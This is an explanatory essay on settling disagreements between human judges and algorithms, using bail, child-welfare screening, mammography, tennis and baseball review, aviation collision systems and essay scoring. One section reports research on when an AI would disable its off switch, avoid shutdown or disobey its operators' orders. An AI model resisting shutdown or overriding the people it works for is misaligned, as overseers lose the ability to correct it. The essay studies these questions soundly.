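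The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's measures, so they probably made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, though they could learn almost nothing about the next defendant from that arrest.

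The default usually rests on the human having more private information than these judges had. They generally decided before the hearing from a written report, without speaking to the defendant. The report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and comments by a pretrial officer, but a doctor who examines a patient learns much more. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how people use a few extra facts on paper than about what they can learn face to face.

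The best evidence for the default comes from a software fault in a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some time after the tool was introduced in 2016, faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, and the screen showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the wrong ones.

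Workers often acted as if they had seen the right score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported their decisions, as the agency later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, against 15% of the others in that range.

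Workers were worse at overriding scores that were too high. The tool labelled the reports it scored as riskiest "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. Workers still investigated 57% of the reports that carried this label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. Below the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

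De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The workers could open the family's records, which still showed the correct history, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who start with the score on their screen might not develop the same skill. The fault also made this an unusually favourable test of human judgment, because the tool had misread facts that the workers could look up. Workers would find it much harder to notice that a correctly calculated score gives a poor prediction.

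The episode also bears on the third premise. Workers corrected many wrong scores, but this did not repair the tool, which kept producing them. The researchers suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, although they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. A supervisor who compared the tool's inputs with the records each month would probably have found the zeros sooner than workers could by overriding scores one at a time.

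A more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), recorded what workers say when they disagree with a score. The researchers transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The county randomly assigned some reports to teams that could see a risk score. Those teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they said the tool relied too heavily on old records and did not account for the family's present situation. The researchers found only two instances of workers changing a decision because of a high score.

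The study did not test whether the teams or the scores were right. But the teams' explanation that the tool lacks context is a poor guide to which scores are wrong, because it applies to every score from a tool built on old records. A useful reason for overriding a score has to distinguish the family from others with the same score, as a broken leg distinguishes one man from other cinema-goers.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

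In all of these studies, AI acts as an advisor. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to outperform either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains. Most human–AI disagreements concern decisions, and people are probably the better judge of fewer decisions now than in 2023.

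A trial of a language model by Everett and colleagues fits the first half of this finding. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 did better than those with conventional resources, which is a good reason to give physicians the tool. A hospital would also have to know how well the tool does alone, and how often each is right when they disagree, to decide whose judgment should stand.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no average improvement. As *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises their explanation, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. The second mistake makes agreement between radiologist and AI look more reassuring than it is, because both can make the same error.

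*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) that people may adjust the weight they give to advice too little as the value of their own information changes. They would then follow the machine too closely when their own information is valuable, as in the broken-leg case, and not closely enough when it isn't. This would explain how the same person can be both too stubborn and too compliant. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would fix only one of these errors.

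Concern for their reputation also affects how people use the final say. According to the same review, Albright (2026) found that a lenient bail recommendation changes judges' decisions even when the information about risk stays the same, perhaps because it protects them from blame if a released defendant reoffends. An experiment by Almog (2025) found that people relied on AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. An organisation that wants people to override machines well therefore has to consider who will see the overrides, as well as what information people have.

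### Asking the same person to look again

The mildest fix leaves the final decision with the same person but prompts a second look when the machine strongly disagrees. The "safety net" in German breast screening is the largest test of this idea so far. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and a consensus conference discussed any that either found suspicious. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used AI-supported software.

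As in the mammography procedure that Debevoise & Plimpton describe, the software labels some mammograms "normal" from the start, and it shows an alert only after a radiologist has cleared a mammogram that the software rates highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the same radiologist has to accept or reject the alert.

The machine rated 3,959 examinations (1.5%) suspicious enough for an alert. It displayed the alert in 2,233 examinations, or about 1 in 117 of all examinations. Radiologists deferred to the alert in 1,077 of these, just under half. The clinics then recalled 541 women for further tests and found cancer in 204 of them. One in 11 displayed alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, and these diagnoses made up 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

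The study also shows what happened in the opposite case, when the machine labelled an examination normal but a radiologist was suspicious enough to send it to the conference.

| Disagreement | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine raised the alarm; the radiologist first called it normal, then accepted the alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | 38 |
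| Machine called it normal; a radiologist raised the alarm | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 1 |

Across all examinations in the AI group, about 14 in 100 recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. The rate was much higher when a radiologist accepted the machine's alarm, and much lower when radiologists recalled women whose examinations the machine had labelled "normal". The two rows can't be compared fairly, because the machine alerts only on the 1.5% of examinations it rates most suspicious but labels 59% of all examinations normal. Recalls against the "normal" label still found 20 women with cancers that the machine's label would have missed. Whether that justifies 1,885 recalls of women without cancer depends on how one weighs the harms.

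Some of the 204 cancers would have been found without the alert, because a second radiologist also read the images. These numbers also don't measure how many cancers radiologists missed by rejecting the other 1,156 alerts, which might appear only months later unless the other radiologist had suspected them. Comparing the groups gives a better idea of the total effect. With AI support, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it (after statistical adjustment), and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this was not a randomised trial. The "normal" labels may also have contributed to the result.

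The second look takes little time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for an examination in the safety net and 30 seconds for one that the machine had put in neither category. The second look also avoids some of the problems in the override studies. The radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the machine's result, the alert points to a specific region that can be checked at once, and alerts are rare enough that each one can get proper attention. Its weakness is that the radiologist has already given an answer and may want to defend it, while an independent second reader would have no reason to.

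### Machines that can refuse to be stopped

A mammography system gives an opinion and cannot stop a radiologist from rejecting it. An AI agent that takes actions might be able to stop a human from overriding it. Almost any goal could give it a reason to do so, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when a machine would choose to leave its off switch working. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch. If *p*(*U*) is the chance that the human allows an action of value *U*, the robot's gain from waiting is

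E[*p*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the expected result of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without consulting anyone.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (8 − 4). If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 8 on average, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore gains by leaving the switch alone, even though it estimates that the action is probably good.

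If the human sometimes decides wrongly, equally often for good and bad actions, waiting remains better as long as the human errs less than one time in three. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, the human has to err less than about one time in ten for waiting to remain better. If the robot is completely certain, it has nothing to learn from the human, and any chance of a human mistake is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

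Designers have to give the robot an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. Making it as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates a preference. If the human in that model is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

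Uncertainty is not always enough to make the machine defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. Even when the human is perfectly rational and the machine shares the human's goals, the best strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown because it knows something the human does not. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less. This is the broken-leg example with the roles reversed. It complicates the default because a machine that wrongly believes it has special knowledge would behave the same way.

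*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers orders instead of an off switch. A human repeatedly gives a robot orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. An obedient robot follows every order, while another robot treats the orders as evidence about her preferences and does what it estimates she would like best. If this second robot has the right model of her preferences and her mistakes, and makes the best use of the evidence, on average it never does worse than the obedient one, and it does better whenever her mistakes lead it to disobey. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to learn from her.

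The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations where the true preferences depended on ten features of each action, robots whose models left out some of these features could do worse than obedient ones. They also disobeyed more often than they should have, since an order that served a missing feature looked like a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features still beat the obedient robot eventually, and they erred by obeying too often.

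Milli and colleagues propose a test based on this difference. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, while checking whether its own estimate would have led it to follow a first order. A robot with an adequate model would nearly always have followed it, so if this robot would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

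These models concern machines that may be wrong about what people want. Software that only misreads scans is a different problem, because its aim is the same as the clinic's, to find cancers, and the clinic can measure its errors and choose a procedure accordingly. A machine with the wrong goal can still predict very accurately. For example, hospital software whose goal is to shorten patients' stays may correctly predict which discharges will free a bed soonest, yet send people home too early. An audit of those predictions would not reveal the problem, and making them more accurate would make it worse.

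A track record therefore supports deferring to a machine only on the aim that the record measures. When the aim is in doubt, human control can be justified even if people are not right more often than the machine, as long as they can recognise and stop some of the worst outcomes and stopping does little harm. In the off-switch game, this last condition holds by assumption because "off" has a value of zero. It often fails in medicine, where leaving a blood clot untreated can kill the patient, and in a moving vehicle.

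Developers' published rules for their models follow this reasoning in part. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows a model that disagrees with the people overseeing it to object, propose an alternative or decline to take part, but not to deceive them, sabotage the work or resist shutdown or retraining. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, sets out a chain of command that places the company's rules above instructions from developers and users. It also forbids models to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals of their own. Both documents leave the final decision about stopping a model to humans, but neither requires the model to obey every order. If a model declines a task and the user has no other way to do it, the model's decision stands.

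## The machine prevails

An organisation can also let the machine prevail by design, and this rule takes three forms.

Under *replacement*, the machine decides every case and no human makes a competing judgment. South Korea's professional baseball league has called every ball and strike this way since 2024. Under *review on challenge*, a human decides first, and the machine decides only if someone disputes the human's decision. Professional tennis adopted this form in 2006 and Major League Baseball in 2026. Under *blocking*, the machine can stop a human action but cannot start one. An alcohol interlock, for example, keeps a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol.

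Suppose a human gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the machine is never wrong. Replacement removes all 100 mistakes. Review on challenge removes only those that someone disputes, so if people dispute 30 of them, 70 remain. Blocking removes only mistakes that are dangerous actions. If the machine is sometimes wrong too, replacement exposes all 1,000 cases to its errors, while review exposes only the disputed ones.

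### When organisations defend the rule

Debevoise & Plimpton's examples of machine authority are a truck whose driver is asleep and an email with a malicious attachment. They suggest that the case for letting the machine prevail is stronger when there is little time, the human is impaired, or a mistake by the machine would do far less harm than a mistake by the human.

Lack of time is a good reason not to call in a tie-breaker, because a second opinion would come too late to prevent a crash. But it does not show that the machine is a better judge than a person who reacts quickly, because that depends on how accurate each is in the seconds available.

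Impairment lowers the human's accuracy, sometimes to zero. But the machine usually also has to detect the impairment, and it may classify an alert driver who glances at the mirror as drowsy. An interlock makes such errors easy to correct because the driver can repeat the breath test.

When one kind of error does far more harm than the other, obeying a machine that is usually wrong can be justified. If a malicious attachment does 1,000 times as much damage as a delayed harmless one, a filter should hold back any attachment with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. Most of what it holds back may then be harmless. This argument fails if stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a truck in fast traffic. It also weakens if needless stops become so frequent that people find ways around the system.

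### The argument that doctors should defer

None of these conditions requires the machine to be the better judge in general, but the argument for deference in medicine does. On that argument, a doctor should hold the belief most likely to be true, so when a system that is right more often than she is reaches a different diagnosis, she should adopt the system's diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues discuss two versions. Bjerring and Busch (2021) hold that a doctor who meets her "epistemic obligation" will align her verdict with that of a superior system. They do not recommend that hospitals work this way. They think the doctor would then violate "central tenets of patient-centered medicine", and they worry that medical AI could lead to paternalism. Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They acknowledge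 that the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its result. Deferring still seems reasonable to them, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts' opinions.

The appeal to several experts has some merit. If five doctors are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If a machine gave the majority's verdict and disagreed with a sixth doctor who was equally accurate and independent, the machine would be right about 80% of the time. But doctors often make the same mistakes, which makes their majority less accurate than this. If the machine has learned those shared mistakes, a test that scores it against other doctors' opinions will count them as correct answers.

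In Grote and Berens's example, the dermatologist and the algorithm are similarly confident, which is also a reason not to defer to the algorithm. If their confidence is equally justified, they are peers, and neither is more likely to be right. Deferring to the algorithm then requires assuming that the dermatologist is more overconfident. That may well be true, and a clinic can check it against past results. An algorithm that is more accurate on average can also be weak on unusual cases.

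The argument also assumes that the doctor and the system are answering the same question. They usually are when diagnosing from an image, but not always when recommending treatment, for which Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure. Even a perfect prediction of how Dr Parker's patient would respond to blood thinners would not settle how much risk of bleeding to accept.

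Finally, the argument assumes that the doctor knows nothing relevant that the system lacks. Pozzi and colleagues object that patients describe their illness in idiosyncratic ways that may not fit the system's categories. This objection is strong against a system that reads only scans and laboratory values, but weaker against current language models, which can take in the patient's own account or a consultation transcript, though not everything a doctor notices in the room. Override records show that people often overestimate what their extra information is worth, so a clinic should test this assumption too.

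The argument therefore works best for narrow factual questions on which both sides have the same evidence and someone can later establish the truth. Even then, a doctor can use it to decide what to believe about the diagnosis, but not which treatment to choose.

### Tennis: review on challenge

Whether a tennis ball landed in or out is a narrow, factual question, and the official has almost no private information about it. The Hawk-Eye system reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call, and Hawk-Eye's reading then replaces the call. In the period studied, players had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded.

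In the November 2026 version of their study, Almog and colleagues examined how this changed the officials' own calls. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes the same way with and without review. They used 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them played before review was introduced. The records do not include the original calls, so the researchers inferred them from where each ball landed, who won the point and which calls players had successfully challenged. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official must have called it in.

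Officials began to call more of the closest balls in. Among balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, which is not statistically significant on its own. The fall for balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line was larger, at 7.7 points, and is significant. The overall contrast between the two sides of the line, 14.5 points, is also significant, but it shrinks to 10.2 points and becomes imprecise when the researchers compare only tournaments they observed both with and without review.

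The rules for correcting mistakes probably explain the direction of the shift. If an official calls an out ball in and Hawk-Eye reverses the call during a rally, the challenger wins the point and the matter is closed. If an official calls a good ball out, the rally stops, and a reversal can't restart it. The chair umpire then has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that decision too. An unsure official who wants to avoid the argument therefore does better to call the ball in.

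Officials who wanted to be overruled as rarely as possible would probably have called more balls out, because challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials' behavior within matches also supports the explanation. After a reversal, they shifted their later close calls away from the mistake Hawk-Eye had just corrected, and the shift was larger when they had wrongly called a ball out. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. The study cannot separate this motive from others, such as embarrassment or learning.

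Another concern is that officials might take less care if they know a machine will catch their mistakes. The researchers found no sign of this overall. Within 100 mm of the line, the rate of mistaken first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But on serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The unadjusted figures below show how review affected the final result. They list the mistakes officials made for every 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line.

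| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, before challenges | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

The study treats Hawk-Eye's reading as the truth, so every mistaken call is a disagreement between official and machine. Challenges corrected only 28% of these calls. Players rarely ran out of challenges, so they probably did not notice most of the remaining mistakes or were not sure enough to dispute them. Replacing the officials with Hawk-Eye would remove nearly all of these mistakes, except on balls so close to the line that Hawk-Eye's own error matters.

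If the officials had gone on calling as before, review would have left 10.2 mistakes per 100 close balls instead of 9.0. Their response therefore made review about 32% more valuable, if both types of mistake are equally bad and correcting them has no drawbacks. If a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, their response makes review less valuable, because they now make more mistaken "in" calls.

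Almog and colleagues illustrate this with Hawk-Eye's reported price at the time, up to $50,000 per court per week, and an assumed 625 close calls. Suppose a tournament counts a mistaken "in" call as a $4,000 loss and a mistaken "out" call as a $400 loss. Review would pay for itself if officials did not change their behaviour, but would lose money once they did. These loss values are invented, and few tournaments would choose them, but a hospital adding a machine that can reverse a doctor's decision faces the same calculation, often with very unequal harms. It should run a trial and count each type of error, because applying the machine to old decisions would not show how doctors will respond to being reversed.

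### Baseball: who gets to challenge

When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind the plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Under the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system, which Major League Baseball introduced in 2026, the umpire still makes every call, but a player can appeal a call to a camera system.

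Under the rules in *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the league's guide, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the cameras confirm the umpire's call. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, within about two seconds and without help from the dugout. A team that enters an extra inning with no challenges left receives one. In spring training trials in 2025, challenges took an average of 13.8 seconds and games had about four, so review added less than a minute per game.

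Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, and the cameras overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers succeeded in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers in 40%. The catcher squats behind the plate and has the best view of the pitch. According to the league's guide, some teams planned to forbid their pitchers to challenge, which looks sensible given these results.

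Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so the 54% overstates the umpires' error rate. In the 2025 trials, players made 4.1 challenges per game, or 2.6% of called pitches, which implies about 158 called pitches per game. If regular-season games have a similar number, the 2.3 calls overturned per game in 2026 were about 1.5% of all calls. The real error rate is higher, since many wrong calls go unchallenged. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that even within three inches of an edge of the zone, where calls are hardest, umpires miscalled only about 20% of pitches.

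The overturn rate also depends on how sure players need to be before they challenge. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season to mid-June, shows that batters won 51% of their challenges on the first pitch of a turn at bat. On a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the turn, they won only 37%. They probably challenged on weaker evidence because more was at stake. If every player became more cautious, the overturn rate would rise without any change in the umpiring.

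Players sometimes let a wrong call stand when a lot depends on it. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first-inning pitch to Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals, with a full count, two outs and two runners on base. The umpire called a third strike, ending the inning. The pitch was outside the zone, according to public tracking data. Marte's team had both challenges left, but he did not use one. If he had challenged and failed, the team would have had only one left. Such limits also affect appeals among people.

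Lee and colleagues found that players often let wrong calls stand even when their team still had a challenge. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters disputed between 19% and 30% of such calls, depending on the distance, and the fielding side between 31% and 65%. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference. Players' decisions depended much more on what they could see and infer at the time than on the exact position of the pitch. As in tennis, review on challenge corrects the mistakes that players recognise, which may not be the ones that matter most. An organisation that lets customers or patients appeal to a machine should expect the same pattern, and people who know little about their case will notice fewer mistakes than a catcher does.

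### How umpires responded

Lee and colleagues also compared umpires' calls in 2026 with those of the previous 11 seasons, using 4.1 million pitches. They distinguished where umpires place the edge of the zone from how sharply they separate pitches on either side of it. The edge moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than expected from the earlier trend, but the sharpness improved no faster than before. Umpires called 33% to 51% fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, depending on the type of pitch. Mistaken ball calls on pitches inside the zone did not fall consistently, and for changeups they rose by 36%.

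So baseball umpires, like tennis officials, mainly changed their threshold and did not become much better at seeing the ball. A new threshold can still reduce mistakes if the old one was wrong, and total errors near the edges did fall. The league introduced its new definition of the zone at the same time as the challenges, so the study cannot separate their effects.

After the cameras overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust the same edge of the zone for the rest of that game. The evidence for this is clearer for wrongly called balls than for wrongly called strikes. The researchers detected no adjustment in the umpire's next game, although they could have missed a small one. An organisation that hopes challenges will train its staff should probably also give staff regular feedback on all their decisions.

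*Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) examines the pressure that the two teams put on an umpire. According to Almog and colleagues' summary, umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from possible challenges is uneven. This would be a worrying side effect, because an umpire should call the same pitch the same way whichever team is more likely to object. Caseworkers in a benefits office could similarly become more generous to applicants who are likely to appeal.

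### The machine's question can replace the original one

The league could have let the cameras call every pitch, but when it tested this in the minor leagues, it found that walks increased and games slowed. Most players also wanted to preserve "framing", the catcher's skill of receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports a 2024 league survey in which 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation. People therefore wanted more than accuracy from the procedure.

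The tests also showed that the cameras and the umpires were using different strike zones. The rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional box. When the league programmed a three-dimensional zone, breaking pitches counted as strikes if they nicked its edges. With a zone at the front of the plate, slow curveballs that landed in the dirt counted as strikes. According to the league's guide, nobody who watches baseball would agree with those calls. The league settled on a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom set at fixed percentages of the batter's height.

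Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, explains in *Automated Balls and Strikes* that it now measures them against this rectangle because a zone that can overturn an umpire in effect defines a strike. That is reasonable for a game, where the league can define a strike however it likes, but it would be a mistake in medicine. If a hospital let a system overrule doctors on whether a patient has sepsis and then scored the doctors by how often they agreed with it, the hospital could no longer discover that the system was wrong.

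Letting a machine decide can still be useful where people never clearly defined what they were judging. *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (Blum, 2026) describes a minor-league trial in which batters could appeal to the cameras when an umpire ruled that they had swung at a pitch. Even experts find the existing definition of a swing ambiguous. A league that wants cameras to decide whether a batter swung has to write a precise definition, which umpires can then use too.

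### Aviation: when advice conflicts in the air

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after an air traffic controller and a machine gave conflicting instructions. The collision killed 71 people. The aircraft had been approaching each other at the same altitude. Both had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that if one crew is instructed to climb, the other is instructed to descend.

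The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a climb command in the Tupolev and a descend command in the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction, killing everyone on board both aircraft.

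If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had relied only on the controller, because the Boeing, which he had given no instruction, would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Having the same rule in both cockpits therefore mattered more than whether the controller or TCAS gave better advice. German investigators found that the published guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory.

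The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets international flight standards, then made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order to manoeuvre even if a controller tells them to do something else. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A pilot may depart from the order only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground.

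The rule meets all the conditions for letting the machine prevail. Crews have well under a minute, the controller may be overloaded or looking elsewhere, and a needless climb of a few hundred feet does little harm compared with a collision. The drawback is that TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, while a controller may be able to see it on radar, so pilots sometimes have to set aside advice based on better information. Aviation authorities accept this because letting crews weigh the two sources would again allow two crews to reach different conclusions.

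The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a machine acts on bad data. Software called MCAS was designed to push the aircraft's nose down if it was climbing too steeply, but it relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots could disable the system, but they had to identify the problem during an emergency. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to exceed what the pilots could counteract with the control column. TCAS instructs the pilot to make a brief manoeuvre and leaves the pilot flying, while the original MCAS could keep acting against the pilot's efforts. Letting MCAS prevail was therefore much more dangerous than letting TCAS prevail, even though both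 systems were designed to prevent crashes.

### When line calling fails

Tennis once used electronic systems to review line judges' calls, but has now largely replaced the judges with them. Wimbledon removed its line judges in 2025 and let the electronic system call every ball. In a fourth-round match that year, Sonay Kartal hit a ball that landed clearly beyond the baseline. An out call would have given Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova the game, but the system made no call because an operator had mistakenly switched it off on part of the court. The chair umpire stopped play and ordered the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

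The chair umpire had the authority to call the ball out himself, but he had seen no signal that the system was off, and its silence normally meant that the ball was in. A machine whose judgment prevails must therefore show whether it has found no fault or is not working. The organisers apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. Two days later, the system announced a fault in the middle of a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, apparently because it had misidentified a groundstroke as a serve. The umpire had the point replayed. The organisers had prevented one cause of failure, but players and officials still needed a way to deal with others.

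A visible mark can also contradict a machine that is working normally. On clay, the ball leaves a mark where it bounces. Clay tournaments did not use Hawk-Eye review during the period Almog and colleagues studied, partly because its reading might not match the mark. The men's tour introduced electronic calling on clay in 2025. In Madrid that year, Alexander Zverev was so sure the system had missed an out ball that he photographed the mark, and the umpire gave him a warning. Marks can mislead, because the clay shifts and players may point to the wrong one. But a player who sees apparent evidence of an error and has nobody to appeal to is unlikely to trust the result. The same problem had far graver consequences when British courts accepted the Post Office's Horizon accounting records as evidence against the people who ran its branches.

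Camera failures disrupt baseball's challenge system less. In the 2025 trials, the cameras failed to track 4 of 88,534 pitches. If this happens to a challenged pitch, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge. If the fault persists, the umpire suspends challenges and the game continues. This works because an umpire has already judged every pitch and stays in practice. At Wimbledon, when the system fails, the chair umpire has to take over calls that up to nine line judges used to share, from a seat beside the net and after the ball has landed.

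## A compromise fixed in advance

A compromise fixed in advance settles a disagreement without anyone looking at the case again. Before any case arises, the organisation adopts a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible pair of human and machine answers, and software can then apply it instantly. The rule is a compromise only if each side's answer can change the outcome in some cases. "Always follow the doctor" is not a compromise, because the machine's answer never affects the outcome.

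A compromise fixed in advance takes almost no effort to apply and treats like cases alike. Its weakness is that it uses only the two answers and no other information about the case.

### Averaging two estimates

When the answers are numbers, the simplest compromise is to average them. Suppose a house is worth $300,000. If a valuer estimates $320,000 and a computer model $290,000, the average is $305,000, which is closer than either. If the model's estimate were $310,000, the average would be $315,000, which is worse than the model's figure but better than the valuer's. Averaging helps most when the two often err in opposite directions.

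Call the typical errors of the human and the machine *s* and *t*, and the correlation between their errors *r*. If neither is biased, the typical error of the average is

½ √(*s*² + *t*² + 2*rst*).

When the human and the machine are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by 29%. If their errors are independent but one is less accurate, the average is still more accurate than the better estimator alone, as long as the worse one's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 1.3.

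Beyond the limit, the better judge should get more weight. The best weights for independent judges are inversely proportional to their squared errors. If the valuer's typical error is $20,000 and the model's is $10,000, the model should get four times the valuer's weight. The typical error of the weighted average is then about $8,900. The typical error of a simple average would be about $11,200, which is worse than using the model alone.

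An organisation needs records of past errors to set these weights, and if it has few, it may do better to keep the weights equal. Berger and colleagues similarly argue that a simple majority vote among people is hard to beat with more elaborate weighting schemes, because it has no weights to get wrong.

### How essay scoring combines a person and a program

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has long combined human and machine scores. In 2012 more than 655,000 people took the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and each wrote two essays. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes two ways ETS used its e-rater program, which measures features such as grammar and organisation.

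For the TOEFL, a test of English, the final score combined the human's and e-rater's scores using set weights. If the two scores differed by more than a preset threshold, another human scored the essay. For the GRE, e-rater served only as a check. According to *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014), the human's score stood if it matched e-rater's closely enough. Otherwise a second human read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, adding a third human if those scores differed by more than a point. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, the permitted gap between human and machine in 2015 was half a point.

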